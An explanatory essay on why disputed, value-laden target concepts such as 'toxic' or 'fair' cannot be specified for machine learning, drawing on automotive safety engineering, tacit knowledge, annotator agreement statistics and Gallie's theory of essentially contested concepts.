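# Why Disputed, Value-Laden Concepts Resist Specification in Machine Learning

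## Specifications, training data and tacit knowledge

Machine learning builds software from examples. Engineers collect inputs paired with the answers they want, and a training procedure adjusts a model until its answers come close enough to those. People mostly use it for tasks they can do but cannot write out instructions for, such as telling faces apart or spotting a person in an image. Whatever the model has to detect or decide (a pedestrian, a tumour, a toxic comment) is its *target concept*.

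For safety work, engineers want not only examples but a *specification*, a statement that settles, for each relevant case, whether the system's output is correct. Two things can stop them from getting one. The difficulty has a *tacit source* when people agree well enough about the cases but nobody can state the rule that sorts them. It has a *normative source* when informed people disagree about the cases themselves, with reasons on each side and no mistake or missing fact to blame, so there is no agreed standard to state. For example, they may disagree about whether a sarcastic remark is toxic or whether a lending model treats applicants fairly. A value-laden concept that competent users dispute in this way is a *contested concept*.

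On an ordinary project, it is easy to confuse a concept that people dispute with one they understand but can't put into words. Either way, the team has no specification and relies on examples that people have labelled, and someone suggests asking the experts more carefully. *Elicitation* is any method of drawing out what people know or value so that someone can write it down or train a model on it. Engineers have studied tacit knowledge more thoroughly than disputed concepts, largely because the people who build cars and aircraft ran into it, and their work depends on specifications more than most.

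### What a specification does

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, walk through ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Work under the standard starts from hazards. A hazard is an event or state of the system that could lead to a crash, for instance following the car in front too closely. Engineers rate the risk of each hazard, set a safety goal that would mitigate it, and refine the goal into functional requirements, then technical requirements, then requirements on particular pieces of hardware and software. At every step down, somebody checks the new, more detailed statement against the one above it. Once the parts exist, tests climb back up through the same levels. (Engineers draw this as a V, hence "V-model".)

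All of it goes into a *safety case*, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. A good safety case has *traceability*, meaning that an auditor can pick a piece of software, find the requirement it meets, and trace that requirement to the hazard that made it necessary. The auditor can do this only if each requirement is definite enough to check.

Refining a safety goal into a testable requirement is hard even without machine learning. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues consider the goal that a car must prevent unintended activation of its emergency brake. Nobody can test this until someone defines "unintended", and one obvious requirement is that the brake must not activate when the system detects no obstacle. In another case, airbag designers refined "accident" into "acceleration above a certain value in a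 certain direction". A pothole then produced the same acceleration, the airbag opened, and a real accident followed. The software met its specification, but the specification was wrong. Because someone had written it down, anyone can see which step was wrong.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 would still apply to a component with no specification, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. (Verification means checking a product against its specification.) Without a specification, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods still apply, assuming engineers can read the component's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only 26% of the verification methods. So for testing, at least, the missing specification is a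 much bigger problem than the opacity of neural networks.

### The pedestrian question

Spanfelner and colleagues saw that driver assistance breaks the chain from hazard to software, because object recognition rests on what they call an underspecified model. Engineers know that every image has a correct classification, but they can supply only samples of it. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) asked, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?", and Salay and Czarnecki repeated the question a year later. They reasoned that a car operates in a human world and so has to sort things by human categories. Rules seem to capture such categories only in part, and examples have to supply what the rules leave out. In 2017 Salay and colleagues even suggested that functions of this kind may be inherently unspecifiable.

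Try it with a dictionary, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) did in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from the French aerospace, rail and car industries. Merriam-Webster has a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Put "person" in the specification instead and the wheelchair user is back, but now "person" needs a definition, the dictionary offers "human", and the writer goes on swapping one word for another without ever reaching bottom. Delseny and colleagues add in a footnote that the first definition was arguably invalid and not merely ambiguous. That seems right. Readers notice at once that the definition has gone wrong, although none of them could supply a correct one. (Who counts as a pedestrian is also, at the edges, a question about whom drivers owe special care.)

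Some requirements can be written without a hard-to-specify concept such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". Engineers can state the second precisely and program it with radar, lidar (laser ranging) and ordinary signal processing. They therefore propose that teams check at the start of development whether they can specify a requirement completely and, if so, write a program instead of using machine learning. They also suggest replacing the pedestrian requirement with the obstacle one wherever the car still behaves acceptably, since a car that avoids every obstacle avoids every pedestrian. The replacement fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

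When a requirement does need the word for a concept, engineers tend to refine the requirement without defining the word. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, refine one requirement about pedestrians from the level of the vehicle to the level of the model. At the vehicle level, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. The next level covers bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around what it finds. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. The performance requirements include a position within 5 pixels of the actual one and an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether a person is present, and the person's pose must make no difference. An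 engineer can check all of these numbers, but they don't define a pedestrian. To check them, she needs a set of images in which somebody has already marked the pedestrians.

### Examples in place of a rule

So the training images serve as the definition. Hawkins and colleagues remark that people in machine learning often treat requirements as implicit in the data, and that this looseness is part of the appeal. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is "not an adequate substitute" for a specification, mainly because even a short specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set covers only the inputs it contains, with no guarantee that they represent the rest. Safety-critical situations are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain very few of them. A model can also learn accidental details of the training images (overfitting), and the streets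 can change after the images are collected.

Training makes a model agree with its training set as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, so citing that agreement as evidence of safety is circular. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a straight line fitted to a few points from a sine curve. The line fits the samples well enough, but no adjustment of its slope will make it the right function. Testing the network's parts does not help either, because confirming that each neuron works correctly does not show whether the car will brake. Spanfelner and colleagues call the result a gap in the refinement chain, where only the sample data connects the safety goals to the general-purpose learning machinery.

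Delseny and colleagues draw a different conclusion. If the dataset serves as a specification, they argue, engineers should treat it as part of the specification and require it to be just as correct, complete and consistent. This is close to the view of Salay and colleagues, who had already proposed that teams write detailed requirements for their data and use *coverage*, a measure of how much of the input space the data reach, as a surrogate for the completeness they cannot achieve. As an example of such a requirement, Hawkins and colleagues say that *annotators* (the people who label examples for training or testing) should record a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the roadway. This rule settles many awkward cases, but it still relies on annotators to recognize a pedestrian.

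Partial rules are the other stand-in. For a function *F* from inputs to outputs, Salay and Czarnecki write a specification as a pair of conditions, *pre* and *post*:

for every input *I*: if *I* satisfies *pre*, then (*I*, *F*(*I*)) satisfies *post*.

A complete specification leaves exactly one permitted output for each legal input. A partial one leaves at least one and often more. When *F* only answers yes or no, a partial rule can be a sufficient condition: an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is very likely a pedestrian. It isn't a necessary condition, as anyone in a wheelchair or half hidden behind a van will show. Being less than 8 feet tall is the reverse, very nearly necessary and nowhere near sufficient. (The 8 feet come from Salay and Czarnecki in 2018; a year earlier Salay and colleagues had put the limit at 9. Robert Wadlow,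 the tallest man on record, measured 8 feet 11 inches, so the earlier rule lets him be a pedestrian and the later one does not. Both are useful rules, and one of them is slightly false.)

A partial rule can also be an *invariant*, a change *g* to the input that must not change the answer, so that *F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every *I*. For example, a pedestrian should still be classified as a pedestrian if the picture shifts one pixel to the right, if it snows, or if the season changes. Invariants have the advantage of not referring to legs or heads. The sufficient condition does refer to them, which leads to what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It defines one concept that nobody can specify using several others that nobody can specify, so a program needs a way to recognise a leg before it can apply the rule to pixels. This is the same regress that occurs with dictionary definitions.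 Engineers can still use partial rules to screen training data, build them into the training, or use them to reject absurd outputs while the car is driving, but the rules cannot replace the examples.

### The semantic gap

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), a safety engineering paper, defines the *semantic gap* as the difference between a system's intended and specified functionality. People's intentions are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the explicit specification. The gap arises partly because the operating environment, such as a city street, keeps changing and cannot be fully described, and partly because the system itself is unpredictable. It widens further as people hand over to the system decisions they used to make themselves.

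Machine learning might look like the cure, since it learns exactly the functions that nobody could specify. Burton and colleagues see a catch. A network may report an 83% probability that a patch of a video frame contains a pedestrian, and then, in the next frame, which a person could not tell from the last, report 26% for a human being and 67% for a road sign. Nobody has to write down the intended behaviour any more, but somebody now has to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. That takes some independent access to the intention, which was the thing in short supply. (Usage varies, by the way. Delseny and colleagues say "semantic gap" for the distance between a concept such as "human" and the data a system actually receives, such as an image.)

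According to Burton and colleagues, some of the functions that move to the machine historically required human interpretation and ethical judgement. *Safe AI* (2022) also traces part of the gap to functions that would otherwise need "non-specifiable properties such as human intuition or ethical judgement". Intuition and ethical judgement are hard to specify for different reasons. People share most of their intuitions about what is in a picture but cannot put them into words. The parties to a moral dispute can often explain their positions at length, but those positions conflict.

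### Tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that shows in reliable performance but that its holder cannot fully state. The classic account is Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which begins from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can pick a familiar face out of a million but usually cannot explain how. The performance has to be reliable, so someone who cannot explain his judgments and is also wrong half the time does not have tacit knowledge.

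The economist David Autor named this observation *Polanyi's paradox* in a 2014 paper on automation and employment. Programmers cannot code a procedure that nobody can state, so computers took over tasks with explicit rules while people kept doing many tasks that any adult finds easy. Autor described two ways around this obstacle. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the machine no longer needs the human skill, or they can use machine learning to infer from examples what people cannot state. Makers of automated cars do both. Burton and colleagues describe how manufacturers confine the cars to certain stretches of highway in limited weather, or to city districts with detailed maps, accepting that the cars then do less.

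In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* knowledge stays unspoken only because someone keeps it secret, hasn't explained it, or doesn't realise that the listener lacks it. Riding a bicycle depends on *somatic* knowledge. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balance, but human bodies and brains cannot use the equations to stay upright. Riding through the traffic of a particular city also draws on *collective* knowledge, which belongs to a society and which people acquire by living in it. These differences affect what can be elicited from annotators. Annotators who have never discussed how to mark a half-hidden pedestrian can agree on a rule by talking, because that knowledge was only relational. They can explain much less about how they recognised the pedestrian in the first place.

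### Checking answers without the rule

Engineers can often do without the rule if they have another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A *label* is the answer attached to an example, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". *Ground truth* is the set of labels that a team treats as correct when it trains or scores a model. Despite its name, most ground truth consists of the answers that certain people gave under a certain procedure. For tacit concepts, this is usually good enough.

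Some expert judgments can be checked against an outcome. Skilled chick sexers sort day-old chicks into male and female very quickly and often can say little about how they do it, but dissecting a chick or waiting until it grows up shows whether they were right. Someone building a machine for the job could photograph the chicks, wait, and label the photographs from the grown birds without consulting an expert.

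Engineers can rarely check labels for street scenes against a later outcome, so they rely on agreement between people. Salay and Czarnecki note that a reviewer can spot bad logic in a pedestrian classifier without a specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians. If five people all see a pedestrian in a clear photograph, the engineer has a standard, even though none of them can state it. In more specialised work, agreement can take some effort. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study by Krause and colleagues in which the labels first came from a majority vote of three retinal specialists. When the same specialists instead settled their differences by adjudication, the same model showed 30% fewer errors. Presumably some of the outvoted specialists had seen something real that their colleagues missed.

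Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose a formal safety requirement that a change to an image should not affect the machine's judgement if it does not affect human judgement. To make this testable, they measured how much change people tolerate. They took photographs with and without cars and degraded them in eight ways, including frost, blur, noise and altered contrast. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and answered "car" or "not car", with five people judging every image. They scored the visible damage to each image from 0 to 1. Damage that no one can see scored 0, and other damage scored 1 minus a standard measure of how much of the original's visual information survives. They then found the score at which human accuracy fell significantly below its level on the original images, which was 0.84 for frost.

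The requirement then follows almost mechanically. Write *m* for the model's accuracy. Over images whose damage stays within the human-tolerated range, the model must satisfy

*m*(damaged images) ≥ *m*(original images).

Hu and colleagues call this correctness-preservation, and it requires ground truth because it measures accuracy. A companion requirement, prediction-preservation, does not require ground truth. Within a range of image damage estimated the same way, the model must keep giving the answer it gave for the original image, about as consistently as it does when the damage is negligible. None of the 13 image classifiers they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, though several came close on prediction-preservation. The shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used network, scored 99.53% on original photographs and 99.08% on noisy ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures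 to training data that did not cover the range of damage people tolerate. The classifiers are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the same form of requirement can still set a checkable standard for recognizing cars without defining a car.

The singular phrase "a human" implies that any human would do. That is a fair approximation for cars in photographs, and whether it holds for another concept can be measured.

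### Measuring agreement

An *agreement coefficient* is a number for how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Raw percentages mislead, because two people who both answer "no" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, whatever they are looking at. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known correction, *kappa*, in 1960:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

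Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each calls 30 of them toxic. They agree on 80. The figures can only fall out one way:

| | Second annotator: toxic | Second annotator: not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: toxic** | 20 | 10 |
| **First annotator: not toxic** | 10 | 60 |

By chance, both annotators would label 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments "toxic" and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 "not toxic", so *p*ₑ = 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. Although the annotators agreed on 80% of the comments, their agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect.

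Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two annotators each call only 10 of 100 comments toxic and still agree on 80, they must disagree about every comment that either of them flagged. Chance agreement is then 0.82 and kappa drops to about −0.11, slightly worse than random, although raw agreement is still 80%. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales. A common rule of thumb calls values between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate", but these bands are a convention with no mathematical basis.

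A low coefficient is a sign that the labels may not be fit to serve as ground truth, but it doesn't show why the annotators disagreed. The two annotators above would have a kappa of 0.52 whatever the reason for their 20 disagreements. They might have made careless mistakes, in which case many of the disagreements would disappear if they read the comments again next week. Or each annotator might give the same answers again and be able to explain them.

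## What makes a concept contested

Annotators who stand by their answers and can explain them may still have only a shallow disagreement. One may take "toxic" to mean foul language while the other takes it to mean cruelty, and a short conversation could clear that up. Other disagreements remain after such a conversation. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) introduces them in *Essentially Contested Concepts* with two remarks about a picture. If someone says that the artist used oils, a critic may reply that it was tempera. Both know what oil paint is, so examining the pigment will show who is right. If one person calls the picture a work of art and another denies it, they can agree on every fact about the picture and still disagree, because they have different ideas of what a work of art is.

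Gallie called a concept *essentially contested* if it produces disputes that no argument can resolve but that good arguments and evidence nevertheless sustain. He accepted that many other endless disputes have the causes people usually give for them, either philosophical confusion or a clash of interests presented as reasoned disagreement.

### The true champions

To show how this could happen, Gallie invented a sport similar to skittles. It has no points, season or referee, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Spectators can judge the bowling by its speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, and each team specialises. One relies on speed, for example, and another on aim. Each team has loyal supporters, and other spectators drift towards whichever team impresses them. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, so everybody may admit that they are the champions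 in effect. Supporters of the other teams still call their own team the champions, or the "true" or "moral" champions, because they sincerely think that team plays best. The teams are therefore competing over the standard for awarding the title as well as the title itself.

Gallie drew seven conditions from the game. The concept must be *appraisive*, meaning that anyone who applies it credits somebody with an achievement that people value. The achievement must be *internally complex*, with several parts that people value as a whole. (Even the fastest bowling team has to aim.) It must be *variously describable*, so that before play begins it would not be absurd to rank speed above aim, or aim above speed. It must also be *open*, meaning that changing circumstances can alter what counts as achieving it in ways nobody could specify beforehand. For example, supporters of the speed team say the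 team has shown what speed bowling really is when the alley suits fast bowling, and what speed can do in spite of everything when it doesn't.

In a footnote, Gallie explains why he thinks all of these conditions are necessary. People can classify a set of facts along several dimensions, and it would usually be absurd to insist that one order of importance is the proper one. Insisting makes sense for achievements, because the order affects what people admire and try to do. The achievement must also be open, because otherwise experience might eventually show that one ranking persuades everybody. In an open sporting contest, for example, a future match may reveal a merit in any team's play that nobody had noticed. Gallie suspected that no purely descriptive concept would be complex, variously describable and open in his sense.

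For Gallie, the final defining feature of a contested concept is that the parties use it against rivals, "both aggressively and defensively". Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word and has at least some appreciation of the criteria they apply.

All this could also be true of people who are merely confused. The speed team and the aim team might be playing two different games under one name, with nothing to quarrel about. Gallie added two conditions to meet this objection. First, there must be an *exemplar*, an original team or line of teams whose way of playing every side accepts as the way to play. Because the exemplar's play was complex, its imitators could follow it faithfully with different emphases. Second, it must be plausible that *continuing competition* sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as fully as circumstances allow. The speed team, for example, might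 never have become so fast without trying to win supporters from the team with better aim. Gallie hedged this second condition heavily, because rivalry might wreck the activity or do too much harm in other ways, such as leaving players and supporters poor because they neglected their work.

Gallie's real examples were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he admitted that none of them fits all seven conditions exactly. Democracy comes fairly close. Some people take it to be mainly the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, while others put equal access to political office first, or the continuous participation of citizens in politics at every level. People who hold any of these views can claim descent from the same long and vague tradition of revolts against inequality, and many political movements have traced their inspiration to the French Revolution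 in particular. Art has no single exemplar, because separate artistic traditions grew up independently. Gallie answered this difficulty, a little weakly, by saying that in any intelligent discussion one can tell which tradition the speakers mean.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, open texture and context

People can disagree about how to apply a word for more ordinary reasons, and those disagreements have remedies that would not end an argument about democracy.

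A word is *ambiguous* when it has two separate meanings. Two friends agree to meet at the bank, and one waits by the river while the other waits outside a branch of Barclays. Asking "which bank?" is enough to settle it. In such a case, as Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explains, the disagreement evaporates once the language is clear. (His book is a doctoral dissertation from the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, and it covers some sixty years of argument about Gallie's paper of the same name.)

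A concept is *vague* when it has borderline cases. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, no particular grain marks the point at which it stops being a heap. More facts won't help, since everyone can already count the grains. If a rule needs a cutoff, an official can pick a number, and few people will object on principle.

A term has *dependence on context* when the standard for applying it changes with the setting. Pennanen's example is a man two metres tall, who is clearly tall but perhaps not tall for a basketball player. The speaker can settle the question by saying whom she is comparing him with.

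In a 1945 paper, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term *open texture* to describe how even a seemingly precise word may not settle a case that nobody foresaw. For example, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether a cat that suddenly grew to a gigantic size would still be a cat, because nobody has needed to decide. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. A rule that forbids vehicles in the park keeps out cars, but its author may never have thought about roller skates or a child's toy car. A judge or park official then has to decide whether the rule covers them, most sensibly by considering its purpose. After a decision about roller skates, people know whether they are allowed.

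None of this addresses the disagreement about democracy. Pennanen borrows an image from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which a vague concept is a circle with a clear centre and a blurred edge. People may disagree about the edge, but they may also disagree about how to draw the circle. A country with clean elections whose citizens have no say between elections is a central example of democracy on one view and hardly qualifies on another. An official could decree that "democracy" in a particular treaty means clean elections. That would settle how to read the treaty, but advocates of participation would still think the definition wrong.

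Gallie himself blurred the line between contestedness, ambiguity and vagueness. In another footnote he says that a contested concept is at first liable to be "ambiguous" and is persistently "vague". He meant that different users have different descriptions of the achievement in mind, and that one proper use of the word is no sure guide to the next. A single word can also have several of these problems at once. An instruction to flag toxic comments may leave it unclear which forum it covers (context) and where bluntness ends and rudeness begins (vagueness). A team can fix both by writing longer instructions. If its annotators still disagree after that, and give reasons, the dispute may well be about toxicity itself.

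### Thick concepts

Most of Gallie's appraisive words describe as well as evaluate. "Cruel", "brave" and "treacherous" describe what happened and express the speaker's judgment of it, while "good" and "wrong" express almost nothing but the judgment. Someone who calls a man cruel says that he knowingly made others suffer, or enjoyed doing so, and condemns him for it. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called such concepts *thick*. Whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, and applying it gives people a reason to act.

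Philosophers disagree about whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like "cruel" can be separated. On one view, associated with R. M. Hare, "cruel" combines a neutral description with an attitude, so a person could in principle learn the description without the attitude. John McDowell argued that this may be impossible. The actions that people call cruel need not share any feature that a neutral observer could pick out, and an outsider who didn't grasp the point of condemning them might be unable to apply the word to new cases. If Hare's view holds for "toxic", a machine learning team can hope to collect purely factual labels and argue about values later, but if McDowell's holds, the annotators' values have already helped decide which comments go together.

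A thick concept need not be contested. Almost everyone agrees, for example, that it is cruel to torment a dog for fun. Williams imagined a close-knit traditional society whose members share their thick concepts and apply them confidently without much reflection. Disputes start when people bring different outlooks to the same word, or give different weight to the things it describes.

### Concepts and conceptions

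When people dispute a concept, it helps to separate what they agree on from how each of them interprets it. John Rawls did this for justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People with opposed views can agree that institutions are just when they draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. Rawls calls this shared part the *concept* of justice. It leaves open which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper, and a worked-out answer to those questions is a *conception*. Gallie had already remarked that the bowling teams in his example hold very different "conceptions" of how to play.

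In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes applied the distinction between a concept and its conceptions to power. The shared concept, roughly, is that one party affects another in a way contrary to the other's interests. Some political scientists identified power by who wins open decisions. Others added the ability to keep an issue off the agenda. Lukes added the ability to shape what people want, so that they never object. Researchers using different conceptions would count different people as powerful.

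Ronald Dworkin's illustration, from a 1972 essay, is closest to the problem of writing a specification. A father tells his children not to treat other people unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of, and he is ready to admit that one of his examples was wrong if a child can convince him. He has appealed to the concept of fairness and left his children to work out a conception of it. If he had told them to decide every hard case by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a conception himself. The requirement that a lending model treat applicants fairly is like the father's instruction. A developer can't test for it until someone has supplied a conception of fairness.

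### Five words through Gallie's conditions

Gallie wrote about democracy and art, not about labels for comments. Still, one can put words of the kind that turn up in machine learning through his conditions:

| Condition | pedestrian | sarcastic | toxic | fair | urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | no | slightly | yes, but as blame | yes | yes, as a claim to priority |
| Internally complex | slightly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
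| Variously describable | hardly | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Open | only to odd cases | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Used against rivals | no | rarely | yes | yes | mainly when care is scarce |
| Exemplar | no | no | no clear one | a loose tradition | arguably |
| Improved by competition | no | no | doubtful | plausible | plausible |

"Pedestrian" meets almost none of the conditions for a contested concept. Calling someone a pedestrian is not praise, and no rival groups are trying to win others over to their own definition. It is unclear whether someone on an electric scooter counts as a pedestrian, but this is a borderline case of the kind Hart described, and a traffic regulation can settle it.

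Readers do disagree about which texts are "sarcastic." Suppose someone posts "Great job, everyone" after a disaster. One annotator calls it sarcastic and another thinks the writer was thanking the rescue workers. They disagree about what the writer meant, a fact the writer could usually tell them. People do sometimes argue about whether sarcasm needs a victim or whether dry irony counts, but hardly anyone has a stake in the answer. A low agreement coefficient for sarcasm is therefore weak evidence that the concept is contested.

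Gallie requires a contested concept to name an achievement, and "toxic" names the opposite. That requirement seems to be an accident of his examples. The political theorist Michael Freeden has argued that people also contest terms for things they despise, and "terrorism" is an obvious case. "Toxic" fits most of Gallie's other conditions quite well. A comment can be insulting, threatening, obscene or aimed at a vulnerable group, and it can do harm even when it is meant kindly. Informed people rank these features differently and know that they do, and new slang keeps changing the cases. But there is no original example of toxicity that everyone accepts as authoritative, and it isn't obvious that competition over the word's meaning improves anything.

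"Fair" fits Gallie's account best, as expected, because it is close to his example of social justice. He found two main descriptions of social justice. In one, people receive what they have merited. In the other, people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share the products so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. He noticed both in ordinary child-rearing, where parents encourage a child at one moment to show her worth and at another to pitch in for the family. Researchers on algorithmic fairness have since also called fairness a contested construct.

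A nurse who calls a patient urgent is partly predicting how soon he will get worse, and his condition over the next few hours may prove her right. She is also judging that he should be treated before others. Nobody disputes that judgment on a quiet night, but when there are fewer beds than patients, people may disagree about whether pain, danger or the chance of benefit should count most.

"Toxic" most clearly fails two of Gallie's conditions, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, which he introduced to rule out confusion. When a concept doesn't meet them, people on each side may still have good reasons, but it is harder to be sure that they are all arguing about the same thing.

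### Contested in essence or only in fact

Gallie's readers have had a lot of trouble with the word "essentially". Pennanen recounts the political theorist Terence Ball's objection that a list of past disagreements, however long, cannot show that disagreement must continue. On that reasoning, people do contest freedom and power, but one day they might stop. Pennanen answers that neither Gallie nor anyone else he knows of inferred from such a list that disagreement must continue. Ball later accepted a compromise from Andrew Mason, on which such concepts are essentially *contestable*, but whether anyone contests them at a given time is contingent.

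John Gray gives a strong version of the thesis, in which the subject matter of a contested concept always provides good reasons to dispute any use of it. No historical survey could establish a claim that large. In Ruth Zimmerling's milder reading, the concepts Gallie had in mind are especially prone to dispute: a dispute over one of them is likely at any given moment, and nobody can rule out another.

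For somebody trying to write a specification, the milder reading is enough. If competent people dispute what fairness requires and have reasons for it, a lending model due next spring has to cope with the dispute, even if philosophers in three centuries will have settled it. (Whether ideal reflection would bring them to agree is a separate question.)

### The charge of relativism

Gallie says that no general principle can decide which use of a contested concept is best, but he tries to show that this does not make every use equally good. His example is a spectator who half-heartedly supports one team. A rival team's performance shows him more vividly what he had always admired in the exemplar, and he changes sides. The first team's firmer supporters stay, but the performance shakes them a little, and they see that their team will have to respond. An argument can likewise have force that people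 recognise even when it does not convert them, and a change of mind can be more or less reasonable, given what the person believed before and why.

Gray suspected that the thesis still leads to a strong relativism. He also thought that if "essentially contested" were itself an essentially contested concept, nobody could settle which concepts it covers, and the thesis would undermine itself. Pennanen replies that "justice" names a valued achievement and "essentially contested concept" does not, so the same conditions need not apply to both. He also reports Robert Grafstein and Milja Kurki's point that radical relativism conflicts with Gallie's idea, because rivals need some common ground to contest anything and radical relativism denies that they have any.

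These replies seem good enough to rule out the view that anything goes. A team that bowled into the crowd, for example, would not be a contender for the championship. But the replies don't rank the serious contenders, and Gallie never claimed they would. He hoped that learning a concept is contested would lead people to value their opponents as permanent critics, but he worried that some might give up on persuasion and turn to force. His answer was that such people never had much patience for persuasion.

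### One concept or several

Gallie's example of the spectator shows that a person can reasonably change his mind. As Pennanen notes, it doesn't show that the two sides were arguing about the same thing, which is a more serious problem for Gallie's thesis. If rivals share a core of agreed meaning, they contest only the details around it, but if they dispute even the core, it is unclear what makes theirs a single concept. Distinguishing a concept from its conceptions doesn't solve the problem, because the distinction assumes a core that nobody contests. Pennanen agrees with most critics that Gallie's exemplar and competition don't guarantee that rivals share a single concept, as his thesis requires.

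Waldron suggested that some contested concepts name the solution to a problem that people are not sure how to solve. The rule of law would be one such concept, and its rival conceptions would be rival proposals for solving the problem. John Kekes similarly held that disputants have a real contest if they agree on the general area of dispute and on the problem that started it. Pennanen finds this promising, but he points out that two people can share a topic without sharing a concept.

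Pennanen examined most of the structures that philosophers have proposed as the source of contestation, including criteria that people weight differently, loose clusters of criteria, a common core with rival conceptions, and a special blend of description and evaluation. He found none that guarantees endless dispute, and concluded that no concept is essentially contested simply because of the kind of concept it is. On his *combinatory account*, concepts are contested because people use a word to put forward a solution to a lasting human problem and press others to adopt that use. The parties may well begin with different concepts, but they treat one another's proposals as relevant to the same question, and in arguing they are still forming the concept they appear to be arguing about.

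Pennanen illustrates this with Finland's debate over same-sex marriage. Some opponents said that marriage is by definition a union between a man and a woman, because it is a Christian concept. Pennanen thinks a definition could not have ended the debate. Marriage serves several purposes, from ordering and protecting relationships to a couple's standing before God, and the two sides disagreed about how it should serve them. The new law, which took effect on 1 March 2017, settled who may marry in Finland but did not resolve the disagreement about what marriage ought to be.

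On this account, one can tell whether a word is contested only by looking at who is using it, for what, and against whom. People may argue at length over "toxic" in a moderation policy, but not in the same way over "toxic" on a drum of solvent. The drawback, which Pennanen accepts, is that people in a genuine dispute may not share a concept. This is less of a problem in moderation. The system has to remove a comment or leave it up, so two people with different ideas of toxicity are competing over the same decision whether or not they share a concept.

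## The argument that contested targets are a separate problem

According to the following argument, even perfect elicitation would not produce a specification of a contested concept. If a moderation team's annotators disagree about "toxic", then on this view the team would not get a specification even if the annotators could put everything they know into words. Developers could reasonably hope to specify how to recognise pedestrians this way, however hard it would be in practice.

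1. A specification settles, for each relevant case, whether the system's output is correct.
2. When a task lacks a specification for a tacit reason, competent judges still give largely the same verdicts. They lack only a statement of the rule.
3. When the target is a contested concept, informed and sincere judges apply different standards, and on some cases those standards give opposite verdicts.
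4. If every judge states her standard completely, the result is several specifications that conflict on those cases.
5. The judges all use the same word, and use it competently, but this does not favour one specification over the others.
6. So elicitation can specify each conception of a contested concept, but not the concept itself.

The first premise is only the definition of a specification, and the fourth follows from the third. The second makes a claim that researchers can check. Grammar is a good test, because nobody has written down all the rules of English, yet its speakers apply them all day. Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments*, took 296 sentence types at random from ten years of the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, where linguists had published their own informal verdicts on them. They then put the sentences to 936 participants.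 The formal results matched the informal ones 95% of the time, give or take 5 points. (The match seems to be looser when people rate sentences one by one instead of comparing pairs.)

The fifth premise is the philosophical one, and it can look wrong because usage normally settles what a word means. If nine English speakers in ten call something a teapot, the tenth has probably made a mistake. But suppose that most people in 1900 thought it fair for a bank to refuse to employ women, and a critic called it unfair. She knew how her neighbours used the word, and she was not making a mistake in English. She thought they were wrong about fairness. Counting uses of the word would only have shown that she was in the minority.

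One conception may still be the best, and everyone might even accept it after ideal reflection. But the reasons for preferring it would have to come from moral or political argument, not from a fuller record of what each judge already thinks.

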